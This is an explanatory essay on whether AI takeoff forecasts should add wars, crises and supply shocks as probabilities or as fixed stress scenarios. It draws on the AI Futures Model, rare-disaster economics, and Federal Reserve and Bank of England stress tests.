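# Stress tests and reverse stress tests versus shock probabilities in forecasts of AI takeoff

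## Takeoff forecasts and the shocks they leave out

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human experts. Forecasters care about when it will come and how long it will last. Its length, called the takeoff duration, is roughly how long governments and companies will have to react while AI is changing fastest. Several groups have built quantitative models that estimate both. Most of these models leave out major disruptions, such as a chip shortage, a loss of investment, or a war that closes a shipping lane. Hardly anyone knows how often wars and crashes happen, and the methods for adding them to a forecast differ mainly in whether the forecaster needs to know this.

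### How a takeoff model works

A takeoff model forecasts the dates at which AI reaches certain milestones, and the gaps between those dates. Its inputs are compute (the processing power available for training AI models and running research experiments) and research labour. Researchers use compute to test ideas, and the good ideas become better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips. Better AI then does some of the research itself. Because of this feedback, which a trend line lacks, small differences in the assumptions can move the results by years.

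Tom Davidson's compute-centric model and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) are earlier models of this kind. A more recent one, the AI Futures Model, comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario AI 2027. Its authors, among them Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, released it in December 2025 and have revised it since. They divide the process into three stages:

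| Stage | Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automating coding | Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| 2. Automating research taste | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| 3. Intelligence explosion | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work |
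| 3. Intelligence explosion | Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI leads the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional |

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The authors usually measure takeoff from the Automated Coder to TED-AI or superintelligence.

The central quantity in the model is effective compute, $E = C \times S$, where $C$ is training compute and $S$ is software efficiency. As $E$ grows, AI can do a rising share of coding tasks, along an S-shaped curve. Coding labour, human and automated, combines with experiment compute to give a rate of experiments, $X$. The two are poor substitutes for each other, so a lab with limitless coders still ends up waiting for chips. Software efficiency then grows according to

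$dS/dt = S^{1-\beta} \times T \times X$

where $T$ is research taste and $\beta$ captures how much harder ideas are to find as software improves.

Once AI has taken over the research, a lot depends on how $\beta$ compares with $m$, the number of doublings of research taste that come with each doubling of effective compute. If compute is fixed and only taste improves, taste grows as $S^m$, the proportional growth rate of $S$ scales as $S^{m-\beta}$, and each doubling of taste takes $2^{\beta/m-1}$ times as long as the one before. If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, the doublings get shorter, producing a software-driven takeoff, in which AI improves its own algorithms fast enough to accelerate without more hardware. The median values in December 2025 were $\beta = 0.315$ and $m = 0.248$, so each doubling took about 1.2 times as long as the last, and progress needed a growing supply of chips to keep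 up its speed. But each simulation draws new parameters from ranges the forecasters find plausible, and in 38% of simulations the doublings got faster. Whether a halt in chip deliveries would stop a takeoff or only slow it therefore depends partly on whether $m$ exceeds $\beta$, which nobody can yet say with confidence.

### The forecasts as of November 2026

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median dates, since superseded, were 2030 for an Automated Coder and 2031 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project attributed the change largely to faster-than-expected progress in agentic coding, in which AI works through a coding task on its own.

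The larger move came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a SAR will likely arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance, depending on the author, that TED-AI arrives before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a SAR before 2029.

Their biggest reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (the evaluators would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues turned this into a 1.7-fold speed-up attributable to AI, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$). Even in the most aggressive version of their own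 model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. When they kept only the simulated histories that matched the estimate, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. An extrapolation of recent progress in research taste gave July or September 2027, and other simple methods gave late 2027 to mid-2028.

Not everyone agrees. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

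### Parameters, slowdowns and shocks

A forecast like this can miss for quite different reasons, and talk of "uncertainty" tends to run them together. A stripped-down forecast that the team published in August 2026 is handy for pulling them apart. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one then has to go from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and the milestone arrives in May 2028. (The November evidence has overtaken these numbers, but the arithmetic still serves.)

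An uncertain parameter is a number that stays fixed throughout the forecast but that nobody knows exactly. For example, surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction for one unusually strong model, pointed to a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which makes the forecast date November 2027. Forecasters can account for this uncertainty by sampling each parameter from a range, and a sensitivity analysis can show which parameters are worth the effort. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), near-complete automation of AI research was delayed most by steeper diminishing returns to software work and a slower spread of automation as effective compute grows. The other parameters had modest effects.

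A gradual slowdown bends the trend. If, for illustration, each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, the date would slip to September 2028. According to the AI Futures Model, growth in compute and labour might well slow soon as companies reach limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy, so its inputs include this kind of slowdown. This change and a similar one for the human workforce added about a year to the forecast of full coding automation, compared with the earlier model published alongside AI 2027.

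A shock is a discrete event from outside a model that changes its inputs abruptly, such as a war that halts chip exports. If growth in uplift stopped for a year at any point before the milestone and then resumed at the old rate, the forecast date for the milestone would become May 2029.

The delay is longer because of the numbers I chose, and it could easily have gone the other way. The important difference is that past data on AI progress can't show a shock that hasn't happened yet. A slow doubling time shows up in the measurements, so forecasters can reject parameter values that fit badly. But a history with a blockade in 2028 looks the same as one without it until 2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, they learned a good deal about their parameters but nothing about the chance of a blockade. Widening the parameter ranges doesn't help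 much either, because it adds simulations in which progress is slow from the start but none in which progress is fast and then stops.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether to treat new AI paradigms as a percentage chance per year of changing the slope of the trend. That is the right form for a shock, but Kokotajlo was thinking of breakthroughs rather than wars.

### What the forecasters say about war, crisis and disaster

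The equations above have no term for a war, a financial crisis or a natural disaster. The authors also adjust the model's results by hand, and could in principle account for such events then. In December 2025 Lifland lengthened the timelines to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Lifland also adjusted the takeoff forecast to be somewhat faster, because AI might automate hardware research, chip production and the wider economy, and because labs might shift to research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo pushed every date back a year, partly out of caution, and widened the distribution at both ends.

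Halstead's adjustments in August 2026 were more mechanical. Halstead gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years or infinity, to represent the automation of hardware work. Each takeoff also had a 25% chance of getting a minimum length of six months, to represent bottlenecks that an idealised model might leave out.

None of these explanations mentions war, financial crisis or disaster. Lifland and Halstead both cite "unknown unknowns", which could be read to include all three, but Lifland describes that allowance as one for faults in the model, and Halstead gives no breakdown. It is therefore unclear how much of either adjustment, if any, is for events in the world.

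For a while it was also unclear what the forecasts covered. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defined the group's all-things-considered forecasts as predictions of "what will happen in the world", which on a plain reading includes wars. In August the team acknowledged that its supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but that in practice its members had not thought much about it and some had been assuming the opposite. Since then the team's forecasts have been conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. The team gave government intervention to slow AI down as an example of what this excludes, and the November forecast of a SAR in 2027 likewise assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

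This condition seems right for a deliberate slowdown. The forecast ought to inform the decision whether to slow down, and it would be less useful to the people deciding if it already factored in their answer. The condition fits a war badly, because few readers of an AI forecast can choose whether China blockades Taiwan. It is also unclear whether a blockade would violate the condition, because if the best chip plants have burned down, very slow progress may be as fast as is technically feasible.

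### The complaint about unflagged exclusions

The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* calls it perfectly reasonable for a forecasting model to leave out exogenous shocks. But it argues that forecasters should "clearly flag when they do this" and, if the excluded events have a significant chance of happening, should ideally estimate how likely they are.

Behind this is a disagreement about why a war would start. According to the essay, most AI forecasts treat any conflict over Taiwan as a conflict over AI. In AI 2027, China's leaders contemplate an invasion or a blockade only in response to the American lead in compute. The same team runs tabletop exercises that begin with the AI race already tight. Taiwan is sometimes invaded in these exercises, and a few end in a third world war. Such a war is part of the takeoff scenario, whereas the essay is about a war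 that starts for older reasons, before either government takes advanced AI seriously. It notes that some observers expect China's military to be ready by 2027, that demographic decline may make waiting look unwise, and that China's 72-year-old leader would probably like to retake Taiwan in his lifetime. Prediction markets at the time gave an invasion before 2030 a probability of around 37%, and one estimate quoted in the essay is that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with Taiwan's leading producer.

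Part of the essay's argument is weaker now. It was written when some of the forecasters behind AI 2027 had median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s, and its author concedes that anyone confident of being well on the way before 2030 should give the argument less weight. The November forecasts put several people in that position, and a shorter wait leaves less time for an unrelated war to come first. The request for a label still holds, because a label takes only a sentence and the reason for it doesn't depend on the date. The November forecasts still leave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI does not arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast for a SAR moved about four years earlier in eleven months, and it could presumably move back.

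The essay's second request is for forecasts of AI progress assuming a war breaks out. Forecasters can try to make these without estimating how likely the war is. The forecast need not be a simple delay, because leaders might recognise the importance of advanced AI during the fighting and start secret crash programmes.

### Ways of putting shocks in

To provide the requested likelihoods, a forecaster assigns each kind of shock a shock rate (the expected number per year), a size and a duration. The simulations then draw wars and crashes at random, much as they already draw parameters, and produce a distribution of arrival dates that reflects the shocks.

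A stress test does without the rate. Someone fixes a severe scenario in advance, say 18 months with no new advanced chips, and traces what it does to the dates. Bank supervisors test lenders against imagined recessions in the same way. (Stress testing an AI model's alignment, which means putting the model in difficult situations to see whether it misbehaves, is a different activity.)

A reverse stress test starts with a stated failure and searches for the shocks that would cause it. The failure could be a forecast that misses by more than two years, or a plan that runs out of money before the technology arrives. Mowshowitz warns of the second kind when he criticizes plans that assume the crucial events will come in 2027 and have no fallback if they take longer. The failure threshold is the value at which the forecast or plan counts as having failed. Many scenarios will usually cross it, so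 one refinement is to look for the most likely of them, also called the design point.

The AI Futures Model could probably accommodate any of these. Halstead's random limits on takeoff length show how a modeller can add a chance event to the simulations. Since August 2026 the model has also explicitly simulated the leading company's training run, so its developers can work out the effect of policies that, like a blockade, reduce the compute available for AI development.

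## The case for giving each shock a probability

Unless forecasters state that they are assuming peace, leaving war out of a takeoff model in effect gives it a probability of zero, which nobody believes. Even a crude guess such as 3% a year is probably closer to the truth, and takeoff models already rely on guesses of about that quality. For example, nobody knows how quickly research taste will improve, but the AI Futures Project samples from a range of possible values. On this view, shocks are uncertain inputs too, and forecasters should treat them like the others.

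### The arithmetic of arrival rates

Suppose that shocks arrive at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year, and that one shock makes the next neither more nor less likely. Cut a period of $H$ years into $n$ short slices. Each slice has a chance of about $\lambda H/n$ of containing a shock, so the chance that none of them does is $(1-\lambda H/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-\lambda H}$ as the slices get thinner. The chance of at least one shock is therefore

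$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda H}$

The expected number of shocks is $\lambda H$. If each one delays the milestone by $D$ years, the average delay is $\lambda H D$.

Take a shock rate of 3% a year, a milestone five years away, and a delay of two years per shock:

| Shocks in five years | Probability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | None |
| One | 13% | 2 years |
| Two or more | 1% | 4 years or more |

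The chance of at least one shock is 14%, and the average delay is 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 years, or a little under four months. (More shocks could arrive during the delay itself, which would raise the average to about 0.32 years.)

The average delay understates how much shocks matter. It is only four months, less than some forecasters have moved their dates in a single update, but no row in the table has a four-month delay. Either nothing happens or the milestone slips by at least two years. A company with enough cash to survive a one-year delay has more than three times the average delay in reserve, yet it still has a 14% chance of running out of money. If shocks came ten times as often and each caused a tenth of the delay, the average would still be 0.3 years, but the company would run out of money only if at least six shocks hit in five years, and the chance of that is less than half a percent.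 A forecaster who gives shocks probabilities should therefore publish the whole distribution of dates, which a simulation produces anyway.

The chance of a shock also depends heavily on the length of the wait. At 3% a year, the chance of at least one shock is 3% over one year but 45% over twenty. The risk of an unrelated war therefore only slightly changes a forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but if the forecast is for the 2040s, the chance of such a war happening first is close to half.

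A constant rate is convenient but not required. If a modeller thinks the danger is growing, the sum of the yearly rates replaces $\lambda H$. For example, yearly rates of 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6% add up to 0.2, which gives an 18% chance of at least one shock. The formula works for any rates the forecaster is willing to defend, but it is harder to say how well anyone can measure them.

### What rare disasters did for economics

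Economists have used small annual probabilities of large losses since the 1980s, originally to explain why shares return so much more than government debt. Between 1889 and 1978, American shares returned about 7% a year after inflation, while short-term government debt returned 0.8%, a gap known as the equity premium. Investors should want some premium because shares are riskier, but in 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott found that a standard model of cautious investors could account for a premium of only about 0.4 percentage points. Economists call this failure the equity premium puzzle.

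Mehra and Prescott's model contained good years and mildly bad years. Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, added a third kind of year, a rare crash. In one version, the crash has a probability of 0.3% a year and cuts output to half its normal level. Investors who fear it demand a large premium for owning shares. The model yields a premium of 6.15 percentage points and a safe return of 0.89%, both close to the American record. If the crash doesn't happen, the premium looks too large to explain to anyone who studies the data afterwards.

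Most economists were not convinced, mainly because they believed that Rietz had to assume crashes bigger and more frequent than any in the real world, according to Barro (2006), *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*. Barro therefore counted the crashes in 35 countries over the twentieth century and found 60 occasions when real GDP per person fell by 15% or more, a rate of 1.7% per country per year. The falls ranged from 15% to 64%, with an average of 29%, and most of them came with the two world wars or the Great Depression. Barro counted each disaster once, when a country entered it, rather than counting every year it lasted. An AI forecaster should do the same, because the length of a war belongs in $D$ and not in $\lambda$.

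Barro then put these disasters into a model in which output has a probability of $1-e^{-p}$ of falling sharply each year, the formula above with $H$ set to one year. Without disasters, the model gave an equity premium of 0.16 percentage points. With them, it gave 3.6 points, or 5.4 after an allowance for company debt, against an observed premium of about 7. The result is sensitive to how much investors dislike risk, and assuming a somewhat lower but still ordinary level of risk aversion reduces the 5.4 points to 2.4. Still, Barro and Ursua (2011), in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, similarly found from GDP data for 40 countries that disasters of the sizes in the historical record fit the average premium without unreasonable risk aversion.

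Barro's finding about the size and frequency of disasters also bears on AI forecasts. To explain a premium of 7 points, the model requires a disaster rate of 1% a year if every disaster halves output, but 13.9% a year if every disaster cuts output by a quarter. Doubling the frequency would be enough to keep the average loss the same, but investors mind large losses more than proportionally, so the smaller disasters must be about fourteen times as frequent to produce the same premium.

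The other finding is that growth rates in the G7 countries during the calm period from 1954 to 2004 pass the standard statistical tests for a normal distribution. When the data are extended back to 1890, they fail. An economist who fitted a model to the later period alone would have had no statistical reason to suspect that anything was missing. Takeoff models rest on a much shorter record. Economists got the missing information from other countries and earlier decades, and AI forecasters could use the same sources. Counting only worldwide shocks, for example, Barro found three in the century, or 3% a year.

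### The fullest application to AI timelines

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) apply roughly this approach to AI in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten things that must all happen for it to arrive by 2043, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities to get 0.4%.

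Most of the pessimism is technical. The first five steps, which cover algorithms, learning speed, computing costs, robots and the production of chips and power, multiply to about 1%. That is hard to square with the forecasts of November 2026, even allowing for the fact that those forecasts concern mental work and not robots. The other five steps are about avoiding derailment. The authors estimated these for 2043 and again for 2100:

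| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it, 2043 deadline | Chance of avoiding it, 2100 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| All five (product) | 38% | 72% |

War, pandemic and depression, the three that count as shocks here, leave a 60% chance of getting through to 2043 unharmed.

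For their estimate of the risk from war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from published forecasts. In one from July 2021, six superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) gave a median probability of 14% to a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. That implies a rate of 3% a year, the same as in the worked case above. Holding the risk constant, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended the forecast to 26% over ten years and 36% over fifteen. They settled on a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, partly because they expected progress towards AGI to make rival powers more likely to attack. They put the chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline at 75%, and 40% × 75% gives the 30% chance of derailment.

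They estimated the probability of a depression the same way. In about 200 years, one depression slowed technology, which gives a probability of 0.5% a year, or 10% over twenty years. They assumed that half of such depressions would cause a delay long enough to matter. They say their figures for regulation and AI-caused delay are guesses.

The odds of avoiding derailment are better for 2100 than for 2043, even though there are far more years in which a war could break out, because the table gives the chance of missing a deadline. A war in 2035 that set progress back ten years would ruin a 2043 deadline but hardly matter for 2100. The authors also assumed that AGI, if it comes by 2043, will come near the end of the period, so a shock at almost any point would arrive in time to delay it. They advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to cut the derailment odds substantially. As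 a rough guide to how much, the formula converts a 40% chance of war over about twenty years to a rate of roughly 2.6% a year, which comes to only 5% over the next two years.

### Does multiplying many estimates bias the answer?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten probabilities in a row "is almost fated to produce low odds." The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that people should not reason this way at all. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. When Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

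One problem is that each estimate should assume all the earlier steps have succeeded. Someone who watches Trump win four rounds learns that their picture of him was wrong, but it is very hard to learn as much by imagining those wins. Forecasters also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid numbers like 95% because these sound overconfident, so they can make the final probability as low as they like by adding steps. If ten steps each have a true probability of 90%, the product is 35%, but a forecaster who cautiously puts each at 80% gets 11%.

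Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They reply that their steps are too generic to rule out other routes, and that they did condition properly. For instance, they raised the odds of war and assumed faster construction of chip plants to fit a world on its way to AGI. They also point out that the same framework gives a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100. This shows that the method can produce high numbers, but not that the low ones are right. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman responds to Yudkowsky's criticism of Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics will work. He agrees that people can mislead themselves with the method but thinks it is probably good in general. In the Facebook discussion of his post, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time.

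The paper's war estimate seems to have a conditioning problem. Much of it rests on Taiwan's near-monopoly of advanced chips, but an earlier step assumes that the world massively scales up chip production, which would probably make Taiwan matter less. Critics also complained that the paper includes events that derail AGI but none that put it back on track, such as an international race or an investment boom. Giving three such events a 5% chance each of bringing AGI by 2043 raises the answer from 0.4% to about 14%. Those chances may be too generous, because a world on course to miss 2043 by decades would have to speed up a great deal. Still, the complaint is fair, and it applies to any list of shocks that includes only disasters.

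A simulation of takeoff avoids some of this bias because a shock only delays the simulated history by months or years, so the forecast doesn't need a chain of steps that must all succeed. But thinking of more disasters can still push the dates back, just as thinking of more steps can push the odds down. For example, five kinds of event that each happen once a century have a 63% chance of producing at least one in twenty years. A forecaster may also count the same lost years twice by estimating a war over Taiwan and a depression separately, since the war could easily cause the depression. In the table above, the chance of avoiding all five derailments by 2043 is 38% if each estimate takes account of the others. It would be 70% if each estimate ignored the others and the derailments always struck together.

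### Combining, scoring and weighting

These are problems with particular estimates, and a forecaster can fix them by making better ones. Probabilities also let the forecaster do several things that a list of severe scenarios does not.

The yearly rates of independent shocks can be added together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's paper gives or implies rates of 3% for a conflict over Taiwan, 1% for a pandemic like the 1918 flu and 0.5% for a depression. The total is 4.5% a year, or a 20% chance of at least one of these shocks in five years. A simulation can also give each kind of shock its own delay and let a war raise the chance of a crash. A reader can then see how much of the spread in the forecast dates comes from war and how much comes from, for example, the difficulty of finding new algorithms.

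Probabilities also let other people check the forecaster. Nobody can score a claim that an invasion "could" happen. In May 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2025. China didn't, so the squared error, a common way of scoring such forecasts, is 0.05² = 0.0025. A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09, which is much worse. One question proves very little, and for rare events it takes a great many to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

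Finally, probabilities keep planners from focusing on the most lurid scenario just because it is lurid. If a two-year halt in chip supply has a 3% chance of happening each year and a ten-year collapse of the industry has a 0.1% chance, then over five years the halt adds 0.3 years of expected delay and the collapse adds 0.05. A planner who cares only about lost time should therefore put most of the effort into the halt. But if harm grows with the square of the delay, as it might for a planner who minds long delays the way Barro's investors mind large losses, the expected harms are nearly equal, at 0.6 and 0.5. It is debatable whether every decision needs numbers like these, but without them the planner could not tell that the choice depends on how much worse a long delay is than a short one.

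## The case for fixing a severe scenario, as bank supervisors do

Every year the Federal Reserve estimates how a hypothetical deep recession would affect the largest US banks, without saying how likely that recession is. Even so, the results normally help determine how much capital each bank must hold. The case for this approach is that people can often work out what a disaster would do long before they can estimate how often it will happen. An AI forecaster who has no idea how often chip supplies fail might still know a good deal about what a lab does when its chips stop arriving.

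### How a stress test works

A supervisory stress test has six steps:

1. Supervisors choose a scenario, such as a global recession.
2. They write down a path for each variable in it, such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates, usually over two years or more.
3. They use models to convert these paths into losses and income for each bank. A mortgage model, for example, might take unemployment and house prices and estimate how many borrowers will stop paying.
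4. They subtract the losses from the bank's capital, add the income, and project the bank's CET1 ratio through the scenario.
5. They compare the ratio with a minimum.
6. They act on the result, for instance by making a weak bank raise money.

A good scenario is usually described as "severe but plausible". It has to be bad enough to reveal which banks are weak, but not so far-fetched that banks can dismiss the results.

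Common equity tier 1 (CET1) is the highest-quality kind of bank capital. It is mostly money shareholders have put in, plus profits the bank has kept. The bank never has to pay this money back, so it can absorb losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The CET1 ratio is this capital divided by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe assets count for less than risky ones.

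Here is an invented bank, with amounts in billions of dollars:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount | Loss rate in the scenario | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 40 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 80 | 50% | 40 | 8% | 6.4 |
| Business loans | 60 | 100% | 60 | 6% | 3.6 |
| Total | 180 | | 100 | | 10 |

The bank owes $168 billion to depositors and other lenders. The remaining $12 billion is its capital, all of it CET1, so the CET1 ratio is 12%. Losses of $10 billion would use up most of that, but banks go on earning money in a recession. Suppose this one makes $5 billion over the same period, after running costs. Leaving out taxes and dividends, and keeping risk-weighted assets at $100 billion, the ratio becomes

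$\text{CET1 ratio} = \dfrac{12 + 5 - 10}{100} = 7\%$

The American minimum is 4.5%, so the bank passes with 2.5 points to spare. If it had lost 12% of its business loans instead of 6%, the ratio would have been 3.4% and the bank would have fallen short.

### The American test of 2009

The annual American tests grew out of an emergency exercise during the financial crisis. It covered the 19 largest banks, which held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system. Supervisors normally keep what they learn about a bank confidential, but this time they published each bank's results. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) explains that they hoped openness would reduce uncertainty and restore confidence.

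The supervisors used two scenarios, each two years long. The baseline followed the consensus forecast of the time. In the "more adverse" scenario, the recession was deeper and longer, house prices kept falling steeply, and unemployment rose by more than in any American recession since the 1930s. To help the banks estimate their losses, the supervisors gave them a range of loss rates for each kind of loan. For credit cards, the range was 12–17% in the baseline and 18–20% in the more adverse scenario. (The loss rates for the invented bank above are within the more adverse ranges.) A bank could use different rates if it had evidence for them, and the supervisors checked every bank's estimates against their own.

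In the more adverse scenario, the banks lost about $600 billion. Their loans lost 9.1% of their value, a worse two-year rate than American banks had suffered even in the early 1930s. The supervisors wanted each bank to end 2010 with a Tier 1 common capital ratio, the forerunner of the CET1 ratio, of at least 4%. All 19 banks met the legal minimums at the start, but ten would have missed the supervisors' targets, by a total of $185 billion. By the time the results came out, asset sales, restructured capital and better earnings than the scenario assumed had covered $110 billion of this, leaving $75 billion to raise. The ten banks had a month to write a plan and until early November to carry it out. They could apply to the US Treasury for temporary capital until private investors came in.

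In November, the Federal Reserve (2009) reported that the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity. It also believed that publishing the results had helped increase public confidence. That claim is harder to verify, since the Fed was judging its own programme and the Treasury already had $216 billion invested in the 19 banks. But the supervisors used an imagined recession to set a dollar figure for each bank, and then got banks to add capital, without anyone having to estimate how likely the recession was.

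### The American test of 2026

The scenario for 2026 was again a severe global recession, with heavy stress in property and corporate debt. The Federal Reserve (2026) set its main variables alongside those of the year before:

| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Up 5.9 points to 10% | Up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Real GDP, peak to trough | Down 7.8% | Down 4.6% |
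| House prices | Down 33% | Down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Down 30% | Down 39% |
| Share prices | Down 50% | Down 58% |
| Ten-year government bond yield | Down 3.3 points to 1.0% | Down 1.8 points to 2.3% |

The 32 banks in the test would lose nearly $708 billion. Their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8% at the end of 2025 to a low of 11.2%, then recover to 12.7% by early 2028. Every bank would stay above the 4.5% minimum.

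The fall of 1.6 points is smaller than in any of the six previous tests, when it ranged from 1.8 to 2.8 points. The scenario also changed, and only 22 banks took part in 2025, so the smaller fall doesn't by itself show that banks have become safer. For example, interest rates fall less in the 2026 scenario, so banks gain less on their bonds, which rise in price when rates fall, but earn more interest on their loans. Readers can trace each of these effects separately to see why the result changed.

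Normally the results help set each bank's stress capital buffer, the capital it must hold on top of the minimum. The 2026 results won't, because the Fed voted in February to keep the buffers unchanged until 2027 while it considers public comments on its models. It has also proposed averaging the results over two years to make the requirements less volatile, apparently because banks find it somewhat hard to plan around a single scenario that changes every year.

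### The Bank of England's hardware shortage

The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), published in June, comes much closer to the shocks that AI forecasters leave out. In the scenario, geopolitical tensions break up global trade and supply chains, hardware components for technology products run short, and energy prices rise sharply. In the first year, American shares fall by about 35% and British inflation peaks at 7%. By the second year, British GDP is 4% below its starting point, the Bank's interest rate has reached 7%, and shares in British technology companies have lost half their value. British unemployment peaks at 7.5%, and after five years GDP is still 2% below where it began.

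In the Bank's scenario, expensive energy and scarce hardware raise the cost of using AI and slow the development of new models. The economic gains from AI then arrive later than people expected, which is one reason the recovery is slow. But the Bank gives no figure for how much AI development slows, and it assumes AI raises productivity gradually. It doesn't include a takeoff, although the scenario runs to 2030 and, on the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, most or all of a takeoff could happen in that time. Takeoff forecasters, in turn, have not included the supply shock in their forecasts.

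The exercise is about private markets. Private equity funds buy companies, largely with borrowed money, and private credit funds lend to companies directly. The 46 participants, all volunteers, include banks, pension funds, insurers and 17 managers of private equity and private credit funds. They work out what the scenario would do to their investments and how they would respond. According to the Bank of England, the exercise aims to learn how the firms' responses interact and whether they would make the downturn worse. It isn't meant to find out whether any particular firm would survive, as the American tests are.

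The Bank therefore runs two rounds. Suppose ten funds each plan to raise cash by selling £1 billion of loans, and each assumes it will find a buyer. When the Bank adds up the plans, it might find £10 billion of loans for sale and buyers for only £3 billion. It then tells the participants what the group as a whole did, without naming firms, and lets them change their answers. Some funds might sell earlier, while others might hold on or borrow instead. A modeller simulating this would have to guess how the funds react, whereas the Bank can ask them, although funds talking to regulators might make their plans sound better than what they would actually do. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises are the nearest equivalent for AI.

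The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, includes findings from information the Bank gathered before the scenario began. The 17 fund managers had invested in or lent to more than 520 British companies, and the median company had debts of about six times its annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. By late October the first round was in its final stages, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Milliken and Seers of Reuters reported that the Bank planned to share the first-round results by the end of the year and run the second round early in 2027. The final report is due in the first half of 2027.

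Claims Journal reported that the Bank was considering turmoil caused by AI as one option for its next system-wide scenario but had not decided. Regulators worry that AI trading agents might all respond to trouble in the same way, that new models will expose weak cyber defences, and that AI shares are overpriced.

### Why the scenarios have no probability

Supervisors emphasize that their scenarios are hypothetical, not forecasts. In 2009 the Federal Reserve called it "virtually certain" that the economy would not follow either of its two paths exactly. This is true of any scenario so detailed: the chance that unemployment peaks at exactly 10% while shares fall by exactly 58%, for example, is practically zero. A useful probability would therefore have to be the chance of an outcome at least as bad.

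But what counts as "at least as bad" depends on the bank, so two banks can need different probabilities for the same scenario. In the Fed's 2026 scenario, GDP falls much less than in its 2025 scenario, but commercial property prices fall further. The 2026 scenario is probably worse for a bank that lends mainly to office developers, but it may well be milder for one that mostly issues credit cards, because unemployment rises by less.

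A fixed scenario makes results comparable. If each bank could choose its own recession, or its own probability for the Fed's recession, a bank could look strong just by being optimistic. When all banks face the same recession, differences in their results must come from their assets, their income, or the models. AI forecasters could do the same. If two takeoff models produce different delays from the same 18-month halt in chip deliveries, the difference comes from their assumptions about how AI progress works, not about what China will do.

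Fixing the scenario also leaves more time to work out mechanisms, which can be surprising. A forecaster could spend months refining the annual probability of a trade war and never discover them. In the Bank of England's scenario, the cost of borrowing for riskier British companies peaks at around 18% a year. A company that owes six times its annual earnings and has to refinance everything at that rate would owe 108% of its earnings in interest each year. But the Bank found that only about 5% of the private loans in its sample mature by the end of 2027, when borrowing costs peak, though half mature by 2030. The damage therefore depends a lot on how long high rates last and on how many of the older loans have interest rates that rise with the market.

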